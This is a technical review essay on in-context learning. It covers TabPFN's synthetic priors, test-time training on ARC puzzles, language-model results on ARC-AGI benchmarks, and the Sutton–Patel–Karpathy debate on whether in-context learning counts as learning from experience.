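|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1's | 0.576 | 0.519 |
| TabICL's first | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2's | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Several families of functions, one per table | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| The same, with strong irregularities | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Several families combined within one table | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| All components, with rising difficulty | 0.819 | 0.825 |

When pretrained on data from TabPFN v1's prior, the network was barely better than guessing. The small training budget probably exaggerates the differences between priors, because the real TabPFN v1 trained for much longer and worked far better. Still, the same network with the same amount of training can be nearly useless or quite good depending on its pretraining data.

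Bouadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of functions matters most and that realistic irregularities, such as missing values and outliers, add a separate benefit. Their results only partly support this. Adding irregularities to the simpler prior raised its TabArena score almost as much as combining families did, and doing both gave 0.830, no better than either alone. They suggest that the network had too little training to benefit from both. Still, the gain from combining families is consistent with the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose transformer could fit lines and waves but not the sum of the two. A prior that mixes several kinds of function within one table trains the network on such sums.

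Prior Labs has extended TabPFN in much the same way, by changing the artificial training data. TabPFN-2.5 did badly on rapid oscillations, so the company added more of them to the data, and TabPFN-3 could then handle them. TabPFN-3 can also continue some trends beyond the range of the labelled rows, which Prior Labs attributes to training on such tasks. For TabPFN-3.5, the company made the artificial grouped and wide tables more realistic after BeyondArena revealed weaknesses on such data. These skills evidently did not emerge from more general ones.

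Knowledge of real tables also enters through the designers. TabPFN-2.5's designers trained about 100 networks with different settings, including settings of the prior, and scored them on an in-house collection of datasets. They then used TabPFN v2 to predict which of 10,000 other combinations of settings would do best. If the in-house datasets were real tables, as seems likely, the prior was partly fitted to real data even though the network never trained on any. This does not let the network memorise benchmark answers, but it does favour a prior that works well on the kinds of table people care about.

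The length of the training context also affects the result. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares versions of TabDPT, one of several models trained on real tables, that differ in context length during training. When the data was prepared the same way, the versions trained on longer contexts ranked higher on a reduced version of TabArena.

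### Extra work on each table

Averaging over several passes through the network gives better predictions than a single pass. By default, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, a smaller version of TabPFN-3.5, averages its predictions over four differently shuffled copies of the table. With only one copy, its Elo drops from 1780 to 1703. Column order should not affect an ideal Bayesian predictor, so the gain from averaging suggests that the network only approximates one.

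Choosing which rows to include can also help. Attention between rows takes about four times as much computation when the number of rows doubles, so Heredge, Villani and colleagues (2026), in *CRUMB*, looked for ways to use only a tenth of them. Their method clusters the test rows, then selects training rows with a similar distribution for each cluster. The table shows the average rank (lower is better) of several methods over the 51 TabArena datasets, with TabICLv2 making the predictions.

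| Training rows in the prompt | Average rank |
|---|---|
| All | 2.20 |
| The nearest tenth, chosen separately for each test row | 2.78 |
| A matching tenth for each cluster (CRUMB) | 2.98 |
| A random tenth | 3.74 |

The full table did best, as one would expect if the network learns from the rows. CRUMB came fairly close to separate selection for each test row and took about a tenth of the time (35 seconds instead of 361). Its advantage over an earlier clustering method grew from 4.9% when the inputs did not shift to 17.1% when the test rows lay entirely outside the training range. Careful selection helped so much that the network evidently does not discount irrelevant rows as well as it could.

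Prior Labs improved TabPFN-2.5, which had been trained only on artificial data, by fine-tuning it on 43 real tables, none of which overlapped with TabArena. But real tables aren't essential to reach that level of performance, since TabPFN-3 later beat a tuned ensemble of the fine-tuned version by 72 Elo points without training on any.

Prior Labs also sells a "Thinking" mode, which uses more computation on each table. It raised TabPFN-3's Elo by 117 points and TabPFN-3.5's by 44. The company says that this mode uses no language model and no real data beyond the user's table, but keeps the method secret. It is therefore unclear whether the gain comes from running the frozen network more times, which would count as in-context learning, or from updating its weights on the table, which would not.

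### How general is this learner?

TabPFN is the clearest example so far of pretraining that produces a useful learning algorithm. The version trained only on artificial tables works on real ones, and it cannot be recalling facts about patients or house prices because its training data contained none. In its basic form, TabPFN ignores the meanings of column names and labels, so it has no semantic prior that could help or mislead it.

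TabPFN also does well on some problems that do not look like tables, such as forecasting, where each row can describe a point in time and the label is the value at that point. Prior Labs tested a version of TabPFN-3 with extra training on artificial time series. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, its error was on average 43.1% lower than that of a simple seasonal forecast. Only Chronos-2, a specialised model trained on real series, had a larger reduction, at 47.3%. The general version of TabPFN-3.5, which had no extra training on time series, later did better than the time-series version of TabPFN-3.

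TabPFN's tasks are much broader than the linear functions that Garg and colleagues used, but they all have the same format. People have to turn a question into rows and columns before the network can learn from it, and they also wrote the prior. Boosted trees contain human assumptions too, such as that yes-or-no questions about single columns are a good way to divide up the data. With TabPFN, people specify which datasets are plausible, and training finds the procedure for learning from them. *Learning Universal Predictors* went further by using random computer programs as tasks, which requires fewer assumptions about what the world is like.

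TabPFN's results may not carry over to language models, mainly because TabPFN's training rewards only learning from datasets. A language model can predict most of a web page from grammar, common phrases and stored facts. Glossaries and similar passages do reward inference from earlier entries, but nobody chose them to cover a wide range of rules, the way Prior Labs chose its artificial tables.

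## Do ARC puzzles require training on the examples?

TabPFN learns well from new tables because Prior Labs could train it on millions of practice tables in the same format. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids, so that such practice would help as little as possible. In 2024, the best neural systems solved ARC puzzles by training briefly on each puzzle's examples. Newer language models score much higher with fixed weights, but their developers have also trained them heavily beyond pretraining.

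### What an ARC puzzle tests

Every puzzle has its own rule for turning one grid into another. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, usually between two and five, and then has to produce the output for a new input. With digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell, a very small puzzle could look like this:

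```
Example 1        Example 2        Question
0 3 0   0 0 0    0 0 4   0 0 0    5 0 0
0 0 0 → 0 0 0    0 0 4 → 0 0 4    0 0 6 → ?
2 0 0   2 3 0    0 1 0   0 1 4    5 0 0
```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom, so the rows of the answer are "0 0 0", "5 0 0" and "5 0 6". Solvers normally get two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

Chollet published ARC in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Cole and Osman explain in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (2025) that he criticized benchmarks for measuring the skills a system already has and not how efficiently it learns new ones. ARC puzzles therefore require almost no language or facts, only what Chollet called core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry.

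This makes answers hard to recall, but the parts of a rule can still be familiar. Anyone who has seen things fall already knows the idea behind the small puzzle above, and needs the examples only to see that it applies. A network trained on thousands of grid puzzles could have learned many such ideas.

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 private ones. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but is much harder for machines, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games.

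### A short training run for each puzzle

Ekin Akyürek, who had earlier led the study of which regression algorithm small transformers learn, turned to ARC with a team at MIT. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, used test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights on the examples of one test task and then discards the update. They started with Llama 3 models that they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles similar to ARC's. For each test puzzle, they did the following:

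1. They hid the output of one example and used the remaining examples as demonstrations for it. A puzzle with three examples gives three such exercises, each with a known answer.
2. They multiplied these exercises by rotating and flipping the grids, swapping colours and changing the order of the examples. The same change applied to every grid in an exercise, so each one still had a consistent rule. They used up to 250 exercises per puzzle.
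3. They trained a small adapter on these exercises and left the model's original weights alone.
4. They gave the model the real question in several rotated and flipped versions, turned the answers back, and submitted the two most common ones.
5. They discarded the adapter before the next puzzle.

The adapter uses a method called LoRA, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

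$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 128 columns in $B$ and 128 rows in $A$, the two together contain about one million, so training changes far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning would. The whole procedure, including generating the answers, took about seven minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor (GPU).

Akyürek and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They tested a model with a billion parameters on 80 of the public evaluation puzzles.

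| Version | Puzzles solved | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29 | 36% |
| No loss on the demonstrations' own outputs | 26 | 33% |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 | 28% |
| No demonstrations in the exercises | 18 | 23% |
| No rotations, flips or colour changes | 13 | 16% |
| No test-time training | 5 | 6% |

The paper describes the main gain as a rise in accuracy from 5 to 29. These must be counts of puzzles, not percentages, because the paper also says that removing the rotations and other changes lowered the number solved by 16, or 55%, and $16/29$ is 55%. The accuracy therefore rose from about 6% to 36%.

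In the row without demonstrations, the model trained to produce each output from its input alone, so its weights had to store the puzzle's rule. It solved 11 fewer puzzles than the full method. Test-time training therefore worked best when it taught the model to use the examples in its prompt, which improved in-context learning rather than replacing it.

Part of this difference may simply reflect the training format. The earlier fine-tuning used prompts with demonstrations, so removing the demonstrations gave the model an unfamiliar kind of task. Hiding each example in turn and shuffling the others also produces more varied training data than three plain pairs do.

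### The full results

With test-time training, the team's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation puzzles. The size of the gain is unclear because the results table gives 18.3% for the same model without test-time training, but the text gives 39.3%, which the table lists for another system.

The best neural result, 53.0% of puzzles solved, came from applying the method to a model that another project, BARC, had fine-tuned for ARC. Adding BARC's program synthesis, in which a model searches for a program that reproduces the examples and then runs it on the question, raised this to 61.9%. An average person scores 60.2% on these puzzles and the best person 97.8%. With ordinary few-shot prompts, a Claude model of the time solved 21.0% and a GPT-4 model 9.0%.

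The public puzzles had been online for years, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that Llama 3 may have seen them in pretraining. On a set that ARC Prize does not publish, the combined system scored 47.5%, lower than on the public puzzles. The score could be lower because Llama 3 had memorised some of the public puzzles or because the unpublished ones are harder, but it is still far above what ordinary prompting achieved on the public ones.

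Before test-time training, BARC's neural model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that its program writer could solve. Afterwards it solved 73.5% of them, so brief training let it solve many puzzles that had seemed to require an explicit search for a program. However, the learning algorithm here is mostly gradient descent, which people designed. Pretraining and fine-tuning provided a starting point from which a few hundred exercises were enough for this improvement.

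### Practice before the test

Cole and Osman had already used a similar method, and an early version won the ARCathon competition in 2023. They trained LongT5, a language model that reads all the examples at once, on many artificial grid puzzles. At test time, they fine-tuned all its weights on exercises made from each puzzle's examples. They tested it on ARC's private puzzles, with two hours of computation for the whole set.

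| Model | Frozen weights | With voting over rotated and flipped versions | With voting and test-time fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, full ARC training | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about a tenth of the training | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about a tenth of the training | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Voting more than doubled the medium model's score without any learning. It probably works because wrong answers vary between versions of a puzzle, while the right answer stays the same. Fine-tuning then tripled the score. With further improvements and more ARC training, the method reached 58%, the highest score on the private puzzles in the 2024 competition.

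The large model did better than the medium one with frozen weights but worse after fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues similarly found that a model's score before test-time training was a poor predictor of its score afterwards, and that their models with one and three billion parameters scored equally after it. Solving a new puzzle in a single reading seems to depend strongly on model size, while benefiting from a short training run depends more on earlier practice with such puzzles.

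Cole and Osman conclude that this practice was indispensable. They argue that it taught the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example, rather than specific solutions. This is plausible, since nobody outside ARC Prize had the private puzzles. But a model that needs so much practice on grid puzzles before it can learn a new one is a specialist, closer to TabPFN than to a general learner.

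Consistent with the results on task diversity, they also noticed that when the examples in a practice puzzle left part of a rule open, the model tended to store a fixed guess about that part in its weights and stopped inferring it from the examples. They therefore wrote puzzles with more information than a solver needs.

### Small networks trained almost only on ARC

A model doesn't need to have read any text to do well on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. Its network, VARC, has 18 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as the 8-billion-parameter Llama. VARC first trained on the 400 public training puzzles, plus about 1,000 program-generated examples of each. It then trained for about 70 seconds on each test puzzle's examples.

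VARC solved 54.5% of the public evaluation puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4%. Akyürek and colleagues' best neural system had solved 53.0% of the same puzzles.

Unlike the system from Akyürek and colleagues, VARC never receives the demonstrations as input. Its only inputs are the question grid and a vector that represents the current puzzle. It learns that vector and updates its weights during test-time training, which is the only way it can learn the puzzle's rule. Keeping demonstrations in the prompt, which let Akyürek and colleagues solve 11 more puzzles, therefore probably helps only models that have already learned to read prompts.

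Hu and colleagues also skipped the first stage and started each puzzle from random weights. VARC then learned only from a handful of grid pairs and their rotated, flipped and recoloured versions, yet it solved 26.4% of the puzzles. Some ARC puzzles evidently need neither stored knowledge nor a learned learning algorithm, at least if people build suitable assumptions into the network. VARC has built-in assumptions about images, such as that a shape stays the same when it moves or changes size. Together, these assumptions raised the fully trained network's score by 27.7 points.

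*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) examines how much each stage of training contributes. It compares VARC with TRM, a 7-million-parameter network that improves its answer by running the same layers repeatedly. The published scores, 54.5% for VARC and 44.6% for TRM, are hard to compare because the two had very different amounts of training. TRM's original method also trains on the examples from the test and training puzzles together, whereas VARC trains on each test puzzle's examples separately.

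The researchers measured the amount of training by the number of example pairs that a network processes:

$$B = D\times V\times P.$$

Here $D$ is the number of original examples, $V$ the number of versions of the puzzle (rotated, flipped or recoloured) and $P$ the number of times each version is presented to the network. A puzzle with three examples, 51 versions and 100 repetitions gives $3\times51\times100=15{,}300$ presentations. With 1,001 versions, the total is 300,300. They ran each network with five pretraining settings, including no pretraining, and four test-time settings. They left out the artificially generated examples and always trained on one test puzzle at a time.

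More test-time presentations improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points. Pretraining helped TRM much more than VARC. TRM's best score was 19.6% without pretraining and 37.5% with it, while VARC's rose from 35.5% to 40.0%. More pretraining did not always help VARC, and showing it more versions of each puzzle during pretraining always lowered its score. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the effect of test-time training is too consistent to be explained that way.

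Without pretraining, VARC scored 35.5%, nine points more than Hu and colleagues had reported. The gain seems to come mainly from training longer on each puzzle, for about half an hour instead of the two or three minutes of the short setting. Such a network learns slowly, but more computation can make up for some of its missing experience. Even with the longer training, VARC stayed well below its published 54.5%, so the generated examples of other puzzles must have helped a lot.

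These networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. VARC solved 8.3% of its puzzles, a combination of networks 11.1%, and TRM 7.8%.

### Reasoning with fixed weights

Cole and Osman gave a reason why frozen networks should struggle. A solver may start with the wrong reading of a puzzle, for example that the thinnest line determines the answer when it is really the line that crosses no other. While processing the grids under the wrong reading, the network may lose information it needs, so it has to process them again under a better one, which test-time training makes possible.

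A model can also solve ARC puzzles by reasoning in writing, without any change to its weights, because it can drop a rule that fails on one of the examples and try another. Its earlier work stays in its context.

Hu and colleagues list results from ARC Prize's leaderboard in November 2025, when such models were overtaking the small networks:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
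| o3-mini (high effort) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 1.9% |
| VARC (single network) | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| Grok 4 (reasoning) | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Grok 4 in a custom search system | 79.6% | 29.4% |

The comparison is approximate because VARC's ARC-AGI-1 score is for the public evaluation puzzles, while official top scores come from non-public sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). All these scores are now out of date. By July 2026, ARC Prize reportedly listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Models with fixed weights had thus gone in about a year from failing almost every puzzle in this set to solving nearly all of them.

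### Learning a game from its context

ARC-AGI-3 has no demonstrations. The model plays a simple turn-based game without instructions, and has to discover by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. This is in-context learning only in the broad sense, since the model learns from the results of its own actions instead of from worked examples. It is also a more demanding test, because the model has to choose which evidence to collect.

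ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results that depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost) | Provider adapter (cost) |
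|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 points higher with the provider adapter. A model with fixed weights can keep what it has learned about a game only in its context, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning also discards some of that learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about three times as high when the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

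The lower score therefore understates what GPT-6 Astra can learn when its context stays intact. The higher score is less suitable for comparing models from different companies because it depends on a provider's own features. Outsiders also cannot read the preserved reasoning to check what the model has learned.

GPT-6 Astra cost less to run with more effort because it needed fewer actions. ARC Prize reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for the state of play. In experiments by Lepori and colleagues, earlier reasoning models often failed to work out even a small grid of words from a long list of moves. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but GPT-6 Astra can clearly build a model of an unfamiliar environment and use it to plan.

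### What else could explain the scores

These results show that a model can solve novel puzzles without changing its weights at test time. They are much weaker evidence that pretraining gave it that ability. After pretraining, developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its working leads to a correct answer. This training could directly teach the model to propose and check rules, which is most of what ARC requires. As of March 2026, the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without extended reasoning.

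That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because extended reasoning also gives a model more computation for each answer. Pretraining text contains many examples of people solving problems step by step, so reinforcement learning may mainly get a model to use abilities it already has. But it may instead create new ones. ARC scores alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because the companies don't publish enough about their training.

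Practice on similar puzzles is another possible explanation. ARC Prize verifies scores only on hidden tasks, so that a model can't simply have memorised the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk that the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 will leak, because commercial models receive them through their providers' servers. The bigger problem is that hiding the test puzzles doesn't stop a model from practising on others of the same kind. Every strong small system described above had such practice, and a large company could generate millions of grid puzzles or simple games. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck left large language models out of their study partly because nobody can tell whether these models reason about a new puzzle or were trained on similar ones.

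Search can also raise scores a great deal, because the examples of a puzzle make it easy to reject wrong rules. Suppose a model finds the right rule in only 5% of its attempts, and every wrong rule fails on at least one example. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

So a model that is usually wrong could solve 92% of such puzzles if it could make enough attempts and checked each one properly. The custom system built on Grok 4 scored 13 points higher than the model alone on both versions of the benchmark.

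Search that generates possible rules, tests them on the data and applies the one that fits to new inputs is a learning algorithm by the definition from Kirsch and colleagues, as long as it works for rules that nobody fixed in advance. The range of problems it can solve depends on which rules the model can generate. It differs from the learning that Garg and colleagues found in small transformers because it uses thousands of written steps instead of a single forward pass.

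High costs also weaken the comparison with people. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns. GPT-6 Astra needed few actions, which is one kind of efficiency, but the evaluation cost at least $17,000 at every effort level shown above.

### What is left of the 2024 claim

Akyürek and colleagues claimed only that in-context learning does not always work for novel tasks without further help, and gave the poor ARC scores of models with a few billion parameters as an example. Later results don't contradict this for models of that size that answer directly. Cole and Osman's frozen models scored at most 10% without voting, and newer, much larger models still need extended reasoning to do well.

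GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra learn new ARC rules from their context, so a model does not have to update its weights to learn one. Test-time training is still a good way to solve ARC puzzles with small networks that cannot reason in writing.

Solving ARC puzzles without training on their examples may still require reinforcement learning and much practice on puzzles, in which case pretraining alone would not be enough. A fair test would score a model with published training data on new puzzles before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of reasoning tokens each time. The puzzles would also have to be of a kind that nobody had used for practice, which becomes harder to find each time a benchmark attracts attention.

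## Does in-context learning count as learning from experience?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of its own moves, but its weights did not change. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, says that a system like this doesn't learn at all once its developers release it. Others reply that the learning happens in the context. The two sides disagree partly about what "learning" means, but also about what models can do and how long the results last.

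### What the bitter lesson asks for

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks two general methods, search and learning, can keep improving with more computation.

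A second argument in the essay is more relevant to in-context learning. Sutton argues that the world is endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods for finding ideas about space or objects, rather than their own ideas. He wants agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Pretraining fits this description only in part. Training produced the induction head and the regression method in Garg and colleagues' transformer without anyone designing them, but people wrote the prior used to train TabPFN. The text that language models train on is also a record of what people have discovered. A model that only recognises tasks from this text contains those discoveries, while one that can learn new rules from a prompt can make at least small discoveries of its own.

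In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton also calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved enormously with more computation, but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back.

### Sutton's objection and the reply

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says that learning from experience means trying things and seeing what happens. Language models train on examples of what a person did in some situation, so he says they can predict what a person would say but not what the world will do in response. He also thinks they have no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. If events contradict a model's prediction, the model "will not change because an unexpected thing has happened".

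Patel replied that models do have this ability within their context. A model working on a mathematics problem may identify an error in its approach and switch to another. Sutton was not persuaded, because the next token is the model's output rather than a prediction of what that output will lead to. He also thinks mathematics is a special case, since a system can compute the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn the consequences of an action in the world.

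Sutton's claim that models do not change is true of their weights but not of their behaviour. After reading enough reviews with flipped labels in its prompt, a large model gives different answers to the same question. His distinction between actions and consequences is also less sharp than he suggests. Pretraining text includes error messages that followed commands and results that followed experiments, and models are trained to predict these like any other text.

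Sutton has a better argument. His big world hypothesis is that the world is far too large for any training to cover, so an assistant will always meet clients, companies and habits that nobody could have taught it in advance. He thinks the dream behind language models is a system that already knows everything and has nothing left to learn. That would fairly describe a model that could only recognise tasks.

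The reply is that pretraining also finds a learning procedure, so the prompt can supply the missing details. Patel writes in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025) that in-context learning emerged "spontaneously from the training incentive to process long sequences". He suggests that models could learn over much longer periods in the same way if information could pass from one context window to the next. This is possible, but the small transformers in earlier experiments learned from context only when their training data rewarded it. Ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for remembering an earlier session, so developers would have to create that incentive.

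Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gives a similar account of pretraining in Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy*. He says that pretraining fills the network with knowledge and, separately, "boots up all these little circuits and algorithms inside the neural net", including those for in-context learning. Karpathy would like to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, because he thinks models rely on it too much. When he wrote his own code to synchronise several graphics processors, coding models kept steering him towards the standard component. This resembles the flipped-label experiments, but it is one programmer's experience with models from 2025.

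### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so Sutton would presumably count it as learning. If in-context learning generalises as well as fine-tuning from the same data, the fact that it leaves the weights unchanged is a weaker reason not to call it learning.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then tested what it could infer from them. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For half of them, the name always came before the description in training. The test gave the description and asked for the name.

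With the facts in its prompt, the model got nearly all of these right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, which is worse than guessing among the four names offered. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and these were never correct. Its near-zero score therefore reflects both this bias and a failure to reverse the facts.

Other tests used made-up words. For example, the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. In-context learning was much better at this. Its advantage was smaller for simple comparisons, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp.

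The largest set contained 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone did better than guessing on reversed facts in this set, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. In-context learning still had a moderate advantage overall. But it hardly helped when the articles stated only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about that category.

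These results show that a model can use facts more flexibly when they are in its context, but drawing a conclusion from a stated fact is closer to reading comprehension than to learning a rule from examples. Tests that focus on rules give mixed results. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used an invented procedure, similar to taking a derivative, and tested the model on new combinations of the procedure's rules. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples, but two later studies with other kinds of rules found no such advantage.

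In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) invented formal languages whose grammars generate strings of symbols. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, up to 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. A model passed their test if it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with small errors. This test makes the two methods easier to compare than raw probabilities would, because raw probabilities also depend on the prompt and on the model's weights.

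Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the language was close to the original. In-context learning also varied much more between models, and its success depended on which tokens served as symbols. This dependence is evidence that in-context learning still relies on pretraining, because a fully general procedure would work equally well with any symbols.

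*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two methods progress as the number of examples grows. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, labeled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted on a grid. The researchers gave Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters up to 200 examples of each label and tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs.

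Both methods improved at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy, but they made different errors. In-context learning worked best when the line followed one of the axes, so that only one number mattered, or the diagonal, so that the rule was which number is larger. With in-context learning, the model's line was too steep when the true line rose at 30 degrees and too shallow when it rose at 60 degrees. The model's familiarity with comparing two numbers apparently biased its answers towards the diagonal. Fine-tuning also did better when the line followed an axis or the diagonal, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

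The order of the labels could completely override the numbers. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair the same label, even pairs that had appeared in the prompt with the other one. This is a serious mistake for a classifier but quite reasonable for a predictor of text, because the alternation explained every label in the prompt as well as the line did. In-context learning treats its examples as a sequence, so it can pick up patterns in their order that an unordered dataset would not contain.

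Fine-tuning pushed the network's hidden states into two groups, one for each label, while in-context learning kept much more information about the individual numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well, though they have shown only a correlation.

### Learning from reward

Sutton has in mind learning by acting and seeing what happens, which none of these tests involved. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of learning in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They recorded an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm as it improved on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history of actions and rewards before it. To predict the later actions well, the transformer had to model how the algorithm improved. With its weights frozen, the transformer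 then improved on new tasks of the same kinds, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

This result weakens Sutton's contrast between imitation and learning from experience. Imitation can teach a network to learn from consequences, as long as the training data shows a learner in the process of learning. Web text contains some records of this kind, such as forum threads where someone tries one repair after another, but they are short and rarely include clear rewards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

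Early language models were poor at choosing what evidence to collect, which is a basic part of this kind of learning. Suppose one option pays out 40% of the time and another 60%, and an agent tries each once and then always picks the one with the better average so far. With probability $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, the worse option pays out on its first try and the better one doesn't. The worse option's average then stays above zero while the better one's stays at zero, so the agent never tries the better option again, however well it uses the evidence it has.

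In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave such problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored well enough, and only in one set-up, where it reasoned in writing and the prompt summarised the results so far instead of listing them. The models evidently had trouble both keeping count of results and deciding what to try.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that much of this weakness is gone. They also meet most of Sutton's description of learning from experience, though his interview with Patel predates them. It seems unreasonable to deny that the model learns within a single game. But the games are small, human-designed worlds, and reinforcement learning may account for much of the model's success.

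A model that learns in context can also use every observation in the record of an attempt, which is an advantage over the usual reinforcement learning of language models. That training often gives a model a single reward at the end of an attempt that may contain tens of thousands of tokens. Karpathy compares this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a correct answer also reinforces the wrong turns on the way to it. Sutton also says an agent should learn from all its data and not just from reward, though he wants what it learns to go into the weights.

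### What a context can hold

Patel offered Karpathy a comparison between what a model retains from pretraining and from its context. Llama 3 has a version with 70 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights have room for

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16}{15\times10^{12}}\approx0.07$$

bits per training token. For each token in its context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes of keys and values for attention, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that this matters. He calls what a model remembers from pretraining a "hazy recollection" and compares the context to working memory.

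However, the factor of 35 million greatly exaggerates the difference in information. The model computes the stored keys and values from the text and its fixed weights, so they contain no more information about the text than the text does. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits, roughly 230 times the 0.07 bits available in the weights. The rest of the 320 kilobytes makes the information easier to use, which may be the more important benefit.

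This easy access takes a lot of memory and computation. At this rate, a context of a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes for the whole model's weights, and each conversation has to store its own context. The computation for ordinary attention also grows with the square of the context's length. Newer designs reduce these demands by storing less for each token or attending to only some of the tokens.

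Models may also use a long context less well than a short one. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in the prompt, because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew.

When the context ends, the model loses what it learned there. Karpathy says "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it", because a model with an empty context always starts from the same point. Many products work around this by saving notes and adding them to later prompts, which can let a model remember a client's preferences for years. But the notes take up space in every new context, and a skill learned from thousands of examples may be hard to write down.

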